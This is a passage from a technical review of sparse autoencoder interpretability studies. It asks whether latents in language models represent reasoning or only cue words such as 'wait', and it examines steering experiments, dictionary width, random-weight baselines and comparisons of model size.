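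Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 latents with the highest scores. They read the texts that activate each one, looked at the tokens it promotes, and selected 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The examples for latent 61104, which they assign to uncertainty, include "That doesn't make sense". This contains none of the ten expressions, so the latent detects more than the list, but it could still be detecting only stock phrases of doubt. The selection method can't rule this out, because it scores latents by their activity near cue words and would find cue detectors even if no latent in the dictionary represented reasoning.

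### Steering lengthened some answers

To test whether the latents affect the model's answers, Galichin and colleagues added each latent's direction to the activations at twice the latent's maximum strength. They first tried all 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four points.

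They took the best nine and latent 3942, which shortens answers, to two more benchmarks. AIME 2024 consists of 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. The table gives accuracy by majority vote over four answers, with the average length in thousands of tokens:

| Latent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
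| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Latent 16778 made answers 14 to 21 percent longer on all three benchmarks. The gains in accuracy are less certain. The largest, 13.4 points on AIME, amounts to four problems and is the best result among several latents. Galichin and colleagues chose the latents using the same MATH-500 problems they later tested them on. A gain of half a point on MATH-500 is two or three problems, so nine such gains among 46 latents could easily be chance.

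They conclude that steering improves both accuracy and depth of reasoning, but steering latent 61104 produced the largest AIME gain with slightly shorter answers. Longer answers also aren't always better. When asked to count the letter r in "strawberry", the model found all three in a few lines without steering. With steering, it kept recounting, reaching three several times and expressing doubt about the result each time.

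Galichin and colleagues also prevented the model from writing the ten expressions at all. Accuracy on AIME fell from 53.3 to 20.0 percent, compared with 48.6 percent when they banned ten random words instead. On GPQA Diamond it fell from 50.0 to 41.9 percent, compared with 48.5. (The scores without a ban match those in the steering table exactly, although one table labels them as majority votes and the other as single answers, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

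The ban shows that cue words have an effect. A model's earlier output is part of its input, so a "wait" can change what it writes next. This makes the steering results harder to interpret, because a latent that only promotes "wait" could also change the model's accuracy.

#### Are the latents new in the reasoning model?

Galichin and colleagues then looked for the 46 latents in Llama 3.1 8B before its reasoning training. They took a dictionary trained on that model's activations on web text and trained it further using the reasoning model, reasoning text, or both. They counted a latent as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of any latent in the new dictionary.

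| Dictionary trained on | Share of the 46 latents present |
|---|---|
| original model, web text | 0% |
| reasoning model, web text | 0% |
| original model, reasoning text | 4% |
| reasoning model, reasoning text | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

When the original Llama reads the same text, with the same "wait" and "hmm", its dictionary has almost none of these directions. A simple word detector would probably have appeared there too, so this is better evidence than the steering.

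However, reasoning training also taught the model to write these words, so a latent that promotes "wait" could be new for that reason alone. The last row also most closely matches the conditions under which Galichin and colleagues found the latents, so ordinary latents from the same dictionary might show a similar rise. Their rate would be a useful baseline.

### Errors in chains of thought

A latent that responds to the style of reasoning should fire on good and bad reasoning alike. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) largely control for style by comparing correct and incorrect steps within written reasoning. They replaced the MLPs of the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step. A set of decision trees then predicted from the graph's shape whether the step was correct,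 much as in *CodeCircuit*.

| Task | AUROC | AUROC of the best other method | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The arithmetic result is strong, but the last column shows that the classifier would still raise many false alarms. On Boolean expressions, only 0.2 percent of steps were wrong, so catching 19 of the 20 errors in 10,000 steps would also mean flagging about 7,900 correct steps.

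Zhao and colleagues also found that the signs of an error differed a lot between tasks. The classifier therefore seems to learn how particular calculations go wrong. However, it may partly be predicting difficulty, like Tahimic and Cheng's latents.

In an exploratory experiment, Zhao and colleagues corrected faulty steps by changing individual latents. This suggests that single latents can affect the result of a step, but changing them may also break correct steps, as with steering in Gemma.

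### Thinking and non-thinking modes

In August 2026, Cheng, Lu and colleagues compared two ways of running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*. In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning as usual, while in non-thinking mode the space for reasoning stays empty and the model goes straight to the solution. They trained a separate dictionary on layer 13 for each mode and ranked latents by total activation on mathematics problems.

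In thinking mode, latent 4416 ranked first on easy, medium and hard problems, with a strength of about 74 on each. It accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. In non-thinking mode, the leading latent accounted for 37 on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking mode follows a stable pathway, while non-thinking mode adapts to the difficulty of the problem.

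Ranking latents by total activation favours those that are active nearly all the time, and these would look stable whatever they represented. The two dictionaries also differ in training text, token count and batch size, so some of the contrast could come from the dictionaries instead of the model.

Suppressing any of the three most active latents during thinking damaged the mathematical notation and the formatting of the final answer. Suppressing latent 28634 also made the model write more, repeat itself and use more cue words, such as those for checking its work. The model needs these latents to write properly, but the damage is too general to tie them to reasoning. The result for latent 28634 also shows that a model can use more cue words while reasoning worse, so counting them is a poor way to measure how much a model reasons.

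### Three criteria and 100 candidates

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that much of this research may have found cue words. The studies they criticise include the one by Galichin and colleagues and one on chains of thought in Pythia. They require a genuine reasoning latent to meet three criteria:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
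- It does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing its logic.

To find candidates, they compared reasoning text with general web text. The reasoning text came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning, or from a collection of questions on many subjects called General Inquiry. They cut all texts to 64 tokens and took each latent's highest activation in each text. The difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, is Cohen's $d$:

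$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{other}}}{s_i}$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the latent's average over the texts in a group and $s_i$ is the standard deviation within the groups. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues kept the 100 latents with the highest $d$. The average $d$ of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. If the activations were normally distributed, this would correspond to an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.77, so a typical candidate separates the two kinds of text only moderately well.

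There were 22 such combinations. Fourteen use three layers each of the chat-tuned Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with a dictionary reused from Galichin and colleagues. The other eight use Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

### Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text

For the second criterion, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens that activate each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. If a candidate represents reasoning, a "wait" in the middle of a news article shouldn't activate it much. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting three at the beginning, scattering three through the text, adding two word pairs, and including the words that usually precede each token. They again measured the change in activation with Cohen's $d$, and used whichever version had the largest effect.

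Between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates responded, depending on the combination. Adding up the 14 main combinations gives 1,400 candidates, counting a latent again each time a different dataset selected it:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Candidates | Share | Range across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| large ($d \ge 0.8$) | 614 | 44% | 23–66% |
| medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% | 6–16% |
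| small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% | 14–25% |
| negligible | 364 | 26% | 10–55% |

The headline range of 45 to 90 percent includes small effects. A $d$ of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.56, and taking the largest effect from several versions makes a $d$ of that size easier to reach by chance. The large effects are more convincing because they are about as big as the difference between real reasoning text and web text that made these latents candidates. For 44 percent of the candidates, a few tokens were enough to produce a difference of about that size.

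### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some of the remaining 364 candidates might respond to longer phrases or to a style of writing. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. For each latent, Gemini saw the top tokens and some texts that activate it strongly, guessed what it responds to, and then tried to prove that it doesn't represent reasoning. It had up to ten rounds to produce at least three examples of each of two kinds:

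- text without reasoning that activates the latent to at least half of its maximum on the reasoning examples
- a paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the latent strongly, but which now activates it to less than 5 percent of that maximum

None of the 248 latents met all three criteria. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of phrases like "We are given". Gemini classified 236 of the latents as false leads with high confidence. Seven of the 12 less certain cases came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the only model in the study trained specifically for reasoning, but these are too few to support a conclusion.

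### Why a sparsity penalty favours "wait"

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn cues and miss the rest of the reasoning. They describe an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue like "wait", which looks the same each time. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and it is spread at random over the other $k - 1$ directions. The dictionary has one latent for each of the $k$ directions, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct $h$ perfectly.

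With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best code sets values smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and reduces the rest by $\lambda/2$. This may almost completely remove a signal spread across many small values, while a cue concentrated in one value loses little.

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, and let the second part spread over 400 directions. Both parts then have the same average energy (the sum of the squared values), which is 1. The cue's value falls from 1 to 0.9. Each of the other 400 values is typically about $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, below the cutoff of 0.1, so about 95 percent of them become zero. The theorem gives an upper limit for the energy that survives:

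$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b} = 2$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The limit is 5.4 percent, and calculating the average exactly gives 1.2 percent. The cue keeps 81 percent of its energy. A dictionary would therefore represent "wait" well and lose nearly everything else, even though both parts were equally strong.

The effect depends on how widely the signal is spread. About 72 percent of its energy would be preserved if it were spread over four directions instead of 400. The effect also depends on the type of SAE. A TopK dictionary that keeps the 20 largest values would preserve the cue and a little over a quarter of the energy in the other 400 directions.

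The theorem assumes that reasoning is spread over many directions with no consistent part except the cue. If rechecking a result always moved the activation in the same direction, whatever words the model used, that direction would survive the penalty just as the cue does. Ma and colleagues call their model intentionally simplified and use it to motivate their experiments. The experiments have to show whether real dictionaries behave this way.

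### Would a useful latent pass these tests?

The experiments are good evidence that a difference in activation does not prove that a latent represents reasoning. They are less conclusive about whether reasoning latents exist, partly because of how Ma and colleagues chose the candidates. Hard mathematics differs from web text in subject and format as well as in reasoning, so many of the 100 candidates may be latents for equations or exam questions. A reader of their top texts would probably not have called these reasoning latents.

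The candidates from Galichin and colleagues' dictionary also differ from the 46 latents that the group selected, though the two sets may overlap. Testing those 46 in the same way would be quick, since token insertion takes about an hour for 100 latents on one graphics processor.

The criteria cover only what activates a latent, not how the model uses it. Gemma's Texas latents would probably fail the insertion test, because the word "Texas" in an unrelated article should activate them. Yet the swap with California latents showed that the model uses them in a two-step inference. A latent for "wait" could likewise depend on a single word and still help the model start checking its work. Ma and colleagues' result would then be correct about what the latent represents, but it wouldn't show that the latent plays no part in reasoning.

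Paraphrasing can also remove the reasoning that a latent detects. If the original text is "7 × 8 is 54. Wait, no, it's 56," a rewrite that says "7 × 8 is 56" keeps the result but removes the correction. A latent for corrections should then not fire, and the procedure would wrongly count this against it. Gemini had instructions to preserve the reasoning, but a language model also judged whether the latent passed. Having people check a sample of the paraphrases would help, as would running the procedure on a latent whose meaning is well established. If that latent also failed, the zero out of 248 would be stronger evidence of a flaw in the test than of an absence of reasoning latents.

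The texts may also be too short. Sixty-four tokens are enough for a few sentences of working, but a model often goes back to an assumption it made hundreds of tokens earlier. A latent for revisiting assumptions might not activate if the text doesn't include the original assumption.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They do not rule out that some latents respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that many latents represent reasoning together. They also stress that cue words and reasoning naturally occur together in real text, and that the problem is telling which of them a latent represents.

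### Steering with the cue words held constant

Steering could help here if the experiment controlled for cue words such as "wait" and "but". An experimenter could steer with a latent and count how often the model writes these words, then raise their logits in a second run without steering until they appear equally often. If steering improved accuracy more than raising the logits did, the latent's effect would go beyond the cue words. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

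Ma and colleagues' steering experiment is too small to settle the question. They steered Gemma 3 12B with three latents, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. They call the changes minimal in their abstract, but the first two drops are large and leave accuracy below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The steering therefore probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

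*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses latents to control which strategy a model follows. According to Ma and colleagues, the method chooses latents that strongly promote certain reasoning words. Steering with these latents should make those words more common almost by definition, so showing an effect on the reasoning itself would again require a control with equal numbers of cue words.

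#### Removing hesitation without losing accuracy

The closest thing to such a control comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They studied how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it came from. At each layer they kept the original model's MLP and trained a transcoder to supply only what reasoning training had changed:

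$$\text{MLP}_{\text{original}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x)$$

Everything outside the hybrid model's MLPs came from the reasoning model. The hybrid showed little sign of reasoning until the transcoders were added, which made its answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90 percent of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

Although the transcoders represent only the change, a language model that sorted a sample of 7,000 of their latents assigned only 8.6 percent to behaviour typical of reasoning models. About 37 percent responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 48 percent looked like latents found in any language model. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that reasoning training may add knowledge of these subjects more than it teaches reasoning. But the sorting relied on top activating texts, so it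 could have missed latents whose role in reasoning isn't visible there.

They then used attribution graphs to find the latents behind hesitation words such as "wait" (about 5,600, or 2.4 percent of the total). Removing these latents made answers less than half as long without lowering accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing the same latents in the actual reasoning model also shortened answers and lowered accuracy only slightly.

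So in this model, most of the hesitation can be removed without much loss of accuracy. By contrast, the ban on reasoning words cut AIME accuracy by more than half, perhaps because it also covered "but", "therefore" and "let me", and because it blocked the words without removing whatever led the model to write them. The model may have had to continue in an unnatural way each time. The two experiments also used different models, so running both on the same one would test this explanation.

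### Which of the earlier results survive?

Galichin and colleagues found that some latents make answers longer, and they present evidence that reasoning training creates new directions in the model. The criticism doesn't affect either result, because neither depends on what the latents represent. The paper's claim that the 46 latents are responsible for the model's reasoning mechanisms is much weaker, because making cue words more likely could explain most of the steering results.

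The conference version of Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues' paper (2026) does not cite Ma and colleagues, whose paper probably came out too late. Neither Galichin's group nor any other criticised group seems to have replied since.

The criticism applies less to Zhao and colleagues' error detection, since they compared steps within the same kind of text and did not rely on any latent's label. Their corrections, made by changing single latents, would remain valid even if those latents depended on particular tokens, provided that the corrections replicate on a larger sample. Cheng and colleagues' suppression results are still evidence that the latents affect formatting and length, but Ma and colleagues' objection applies if one interprets them as results about reasoning.

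### Groups of latents and longer pieces of text

A group of latents may carry information about reasoning that no single latent does. Vasson and colleagues found that 64 latents together did much better than the best single one for the roles of variables. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trains a dictionary on whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. A small neural network then uses all of a step's latents to predict whether the step is correct and whether it is logical. The network was at least 10 percent more accurate than always guessing the more common answer, and it did better with the latents than with the original activations.

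This improves on many of the single-latent results, but it still tests only prediction. A group of latents can pick up a text's style just as a single latent can, and more latents give the classifier more surface clues to combine. Hesitant wording, for instance, might be more common in wrong steps. One could apply Ma and colleagues' tests to groups too, by paraphrasing correct and incorrect steps, inserting "wait" into both, and checking whether the classifier's predictions stay the same.

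*Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which cites Ma and colleagues, also trains its dictionaries on chunks of text. Longer units should make it easier to represent ideas that take a whole sentence to express. But they don't remove the bias the theorem describes, because chunks can also contain recurring cues.

### A control with GPT-2 small

There is little comparable work on GPT-2. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) uses GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model, and trains a dictionary of only 256 latents on reasoning prompts. It averages the activations over each prompt before training, so its latents can distinguish types of prompt but can't mark the moment when a model corrects itself.

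GPT-2 small would be useful mainly as a control. It has almost no chance of solving the problems in s1K, but it can process the text of their solutions. One could apply Ma and colleagues' selection by Cohen's $d$ to Bloom's dictionaries and measure how many latents separate this text from web text, and how well they do so. If GPT-2 small had nearly as many as Gemma 3, with similar top tokens, most of the candidates in the larger models would probably reflect wording and subject matter. Candidates with no counterpart in GPT-2 small would then be the first to test.

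## Do the differences come from model size, training data or the dictionary?

Gemma 2 2B has about twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and was trained on more text. A different team trained its dictionaries, using a different method. When a latent in Gemma passes a test that latents in GPT-2 small fail, any of these differences could be the reason. The Java bug results therefore can't separate the effects of model size, training data and dictionary.

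Each explanation makes its own prediction:

| Explanation | What to vary | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | number of parameters, with the same training text and dictionary method | larger models have more latents that depend on what code does or how the text uses a number |
| Training data | amount of text or its share of code, at one model size | models that read more code have more of these latents |
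| Dictionary | width, sparsity, layer or dictionary training text, for one unchanged model | the number of these latents changes although the model stays the same |

More than one of these factors could contribute to the differences. The effects of model size and training data could also depend on each other, since a small model may have no room for extra features however much code it is trained on.

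The models' training data differ a lot. GPT-2 small was trained on web pages that probably contain little code. Code makes up about 8 percent of Pythia's data, which also includes mathematics, and about 17 percent of Llama 3.1's. Llama and Gemma were also trained on far more text than GPT-2 small or Pythia.

Dictionary width is unlikely to explain why GPT-2 small's latents look shallow. Bloom's dictionaries for that model have 32 latents for each of the 768 dimensions of its residual stream. The narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have only about 7 per dimension, and Llama Scope's have 8 or 32. The method and text used to train the dictionaries could still matter.

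### Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on word problems

*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on model size. It compares Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on the school word problems in GSM8K. Both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokens.

Each problem appeared in two formats. The plain prompt contained only the problem, while the chain-of-thought prompt put the same three worked examples before every problem. The experimenters recorded activations before the models had written any reasoning of their own, so "chain of thought" here means worked examples in the prompt.

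Chen and colleagues recorded the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of the prompt. They trained a separate SAE for each model and format, with either four or eight latents per dimension. Then they copied the strengths of a set $S$ of latents from the chain-of-thought run into the plain run and left the others alone:

$$h_{\text{patch}}[S] = h_{\text{CoT}}[S], \qquad h_{\text{patch}}[\bar{S}] = h_{\text{plain}}[\bar{S}]$$

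They decoded the result, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. With natural logarithms, an increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The set $S$ contained the $K$ latents whose strengths differed most between the two runs, with $K$ between 2 and 128.

| Latents per dimension | Pythia-70M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | falls steadily after $K = 4$, to about −8 | above +2.5 at $K = 2$, then declines to about +1.8 |
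| 8 | below zero throughout, about −3 at its lowest | above +3.2 at $K = 2$, then settles near +2.4 |

In the small model, the change for a single problem could reach 30 in either direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is a clear scale threshold and that worked examples produce useful latents only in the larger model.

#### Random latents did better

This is hard to accept because, in their own control on Pythia-2.8B, copying $K$ random latents often helped more than copying the $K$ that differed most. In their example, the figure for the correct answer rises from 1.2 to 4.3. They infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active latents.

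But the random latents came from the full dictionary. In a sparse dictionary, almost all latents are zero in both runs, so copying their values from one run to the other changes nothing. If 100 of the 10,240 latents in the narrower dictionary for Pythia-2.8B are active in at least one of the two runs, a random draw of 20 would miss all of them about 82 percent of the time.

The gain may come partly from the decoding step. The patched run gives the later layers a reconstruction of the activation, and if the baseline run used the original activation, the reconstruction error alone could change the answer's probability. This would explain why copying more than two latents doesn't increase the effect. Decoding without copying any latents ($K = 0$) would measure how much of the gain comes from reconstruction error.

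The separate dictionaries may also be a problem, because latent 17 in the chain-of-thought dictionary has no connection to latent 17 in the plain one. The description of the swap mentions one encoder but not which dictionary it belongs to. If the two sets of strengths came from different dictionaries, copying them by latent number would insert unrelated latents, and there would be no reason for the top $K$ to do better than random ones.

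#### What the copied latents could carry

Layer 2 is a third of the way through Pythia-70M but only a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B. The larger model has probably not computed the answer to a word problem by then. Its activations may well encode that the prompt contains questions with answers, which would make numbers, including the correct one, more likely as the next token.

One could test this by copying latents from a chain-of-thought prompt about a different problem. If the correct answer gained as much, the latents would be carrying the format of the prompt. The length limit of 256 tokens is also worth checking, since three worked examples and a new problem may not fit. If the software cut off the end of the prompt, the last token would lie inside the examples and be the same for every problem.

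Chen and colleagues don't report how many problems either model solves. Pythia-2.8B probably solves very few, because GSM8K problems take several steps of arithmetic and the model wasn't trained to follow instructions. A gain of 3.2 multiplies the probability of the right answer by about 25, but that could be a rise from one in a million to 25 in a million. Problems the model can solve, such as sums of one-digit numbers, would give a clearer result.

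#### Label scores close to zero

They also had GPT-3.5 label 50 latents from each dictionary and scored the labels by the correlation between predicted and actual activity:

| Model | Chain-of-thought latents | Plain latents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.935 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.056 | −0.013 | 0.004 |

The difference in the larger model is probably not due to sampling chance, but both kinds of label are nearly useless. A correlation of 0.056 accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variation in a latent's activity. By comparison, the label for the digit 5 in Cunningham and colleagues' Pythia dictionary scored 0.57. With average scores this low, the table is weak evidence on whether model size makes latents more meaningful.

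The chain-of-thought prompts also left more residual stream activations close to zero, especially in Pythia-2.8B. Chen and colleagues interpret this as more focused computation, but their measure counts activations below a fixed threshold, so it would also rise if all activations became slightly smaller.

Even without these problems, comparing two model sizes wouldn't show where a threshold lies. GPT-2 small falls between them, and the result doesn't show which of the two it resembles more.

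### What a wider dictionary changes

The effect of width is easier to isolate, because one can train several dictionaries on the same model. Lieberum and colleagues released a series for this purpose at one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The widths double from about 16,000 latents to 524,000, and the sparsity settings stay the same. (The narrowest dictionaries trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, so the match isn't perfect.)

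Wider dictionaries reconstructed the activations better with the same number of active latents, and their typical latent fired less often. This fits feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specialised latents in a wider one. For example, a narrow dictionary might have one latent for closing brackets, while a wider one has separate latents for closing brackets in Python and in LaTeX. The wider dictionary would then have more detailed code latents, even though the model is the same.

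Some of these specialised latents may not match any feature in the model. Suppose the model has one feature for Python and another for closing brackets. Representing a closing bracket in Python with two latents incurs an L0 penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single latent for the combination incurs only $\lambda$, so training can favour adding that latent if the dictionary has room. Lieberum and colleagues consider this plausible and leave open whether it makes dictionaries more or less useful.

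He and colleagues offer a counterexample from Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 15, one latent in their 128,000-latent dictionary fires only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrower dictionaries responds to historical movements in general. They conclude that wider dictionaries learn new features. But the Brexit latent could also be a specialised part of the broader one, which would be ordinary splitting. Either way, the example shows that a latent's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

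*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests several kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and finds that latents in wider dictionaries tend to respond less reliably to new text of the kind they seem to detect. A latent for undefined variables in a very wide dictionary might therefore miss many undefined variables.

Wider dictionaries also make contrastive selection riskier, because the largest t-statistic expected by chance rises from about 4.0 among 16,000 latents to about 4.9 among a million. Studies that pick the best latent therefore need a stricter cutoff when the dictionary is wider.

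The text used to train a dictionary matters too. Lieberum and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text from different parts of the Pile. Its predictions worsened least on a collection of mathematics problems and most on European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspect that the mathematics is easy because it is formulaic, and that the proceedings are hard because the dictionaries were trained mainly on English.

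The dictionaries could achieve this good result for mathematics without capturing the calculations, because most of the tokens in a question like "What is 36 plus 59?" belong to a template that a model can predict without adding anything. Measuring the damage only at the digits of the answer would be more informative.

### Dictionaries for models with random weights

If a dictionary for an untrained model has convincing latents, those latents can't reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with 64 latents per dimension in the main experiments. They used several versions of each model:

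- the normal trained model
- models with random weights that match the mean and variance of the trained ones, in one case keeping the trained token vectors
- the model's actual starting weights, before any training
- a control in which a token gets a new random vector every time it occurs

A large Llama model labelled 100 latents from each dictionary. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models, scores were noticeably lower for random weights than for trained ones.

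A toy model suggests why. Suppose the token vectors are sums of a few features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, so an SAE could still find the features. `return` would therefore stay recognisable in a random network, and a dictionary could easily have an accurately labelled latent for it. This means an accurate label on GPT-2 small's return-statement latent is no evidence that the model has learned anything about functions.

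Scores also rose with model size for every version except the control, including the random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that this happens because the dictionaries grow with the models, from about 33,000 latents for Pythia-70M to 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B, which makes the latents more specific and the labels easier to apply. If a study finds that latents in larger models have better labels, the larger dictionaries could therefore explain the result even if learning played no part.

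#### Token entropy

One measure did separate trained from random weights. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activate it most and calculated how its total activity was divided among different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, and the base of the logarithm only sets the unit. In base 2, a latent that fires only on `return` has $H = 0$, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has $H = 3$. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers. With random weights, entropy was usually lower and didn't increase with depth, so these latents stayed close to firing on single tokens. Training therefore produces latents that a random network lacks, even though the label scores don't show the difference.

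High entropy alone isn't enough evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned, because the control's latents also had high entropy in every layer, firing on many different tokens for no reason. A latent that has high entropy and a label that predicts its activity is a better candidate, although a latent for the general look of Python code would also meet both criteria.

Heap and colleagues argue that average label scores can't show whether a trained model's dictionary contains anything of interest, though they don't claim that it contains nothing. They say studies should include a random model as a baseline, which most of the code and number studies of Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 small have not done.

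### What latents add to an ordinary probe

A probe on the original activations helps distinguish differences caused by the model from those caused by its dictionary. If both the probe and the latents fail in GPT-2 small, the activations probably don't contain the information in a simple form. If the probe succeeds and the latents fail, the dictionary is the problem.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* makes this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B and repeats the main parts with Llama 3.1 8B. Some tasks involve recognising C, Python or HTML, and one involves arithmetic. For each task, the experimenters selected the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods that use the original activations.

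The researchers used a validation set to select the best method for each task, first without the latent probes and then with them, so that the test results couldn't influence the choice. In Gemma, the latent probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered average performance on new data. They also didn't help on average when there were few examples, unequal classes or wrong labels.

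The choice of baseline greatly affects how well latent probes appear to perform. On 19.6 percent of a sample of 60 tasks, latent probes using the highest activation from anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes using only the last token. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, that share fell to 8.7 percent. A comparison between models could mislead in the same way if one model's latents were tested against a weaker baseline.

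The latent probes did better with dictionaries that had more active latents per token, but dictionary width hardly affected them. A comparison of eight kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B showed a slight advantage for newer kinds, well within the variation between tasks. Sparsity therefore seems to matter more for prediction than width or SAE type. This may not hold for steering or ablation, which the experiments didn't cover.

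#### A code latent that measured length

The tasks also revealed a latent that researchers studying code could easily misinterpret. Latent 106376 in Gemma 2 9B has an automated label describing mathematical or programming notation, but by itself it separated news articles by topic with an AUROC of about 0.99 on three tasks. It was responding to text length, which differed between the classes, and it scored 1.0 on a task that required separating short texts from long ones.

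If the code samples in an experiment were longer than the prose samples, this latent would look like an excellent code detector, and its label would seem to confirm that. Comparing texts of equal length, such as the 64-token snippets in Ma and colleagues' reasoning study, would prevent this mistake.

Another latent in the same model detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. So a latent can depend on particular words even in a 9-billion-parameter model with a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

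### Comparisons across sizes and through training

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the broadest comparison of model sizes so far, covering seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Every dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 20 are active per token on average. Each latent $j$ has a learned coefficient $\lambda_j$, which is larger if the latent's activity tends to last over more tokens.

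The median coefficient rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. The rank correlation between model size and median coefficient was 0.927 across all ten models and 0.893 within Pythia. The Pythia result is more useful because those models were all trained on the same text. The paper suggests that larger models can track longer contexts and use more features for them.

This is some of the best evidence for a real effect of model size, but the dictionaries all have 16,384 latents, whatever the size of the model. That gives Pythia-160M about 21 latents per dimension and Pythia-12B only about 3. A dictionary with so few latents per dimension may favour broad latents that stay active for many tokens. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of latents per dimension would show whether the trend still holds.

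A latent that stays active for longer also doesn't necessarily represent something deeper. A latent for "this is Python" could stay active for a whole file while responding only to formatting, and a latent for a carry in addition might be needed at only one token.

Training checkpoints offer a way to study the amount of text without changing the model's size. The obstacle is that two dictionaries can have different latents even when they describe the same model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoids this by fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints at once, in its case to the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. For checkpoint $t$, such a dictionary has the form

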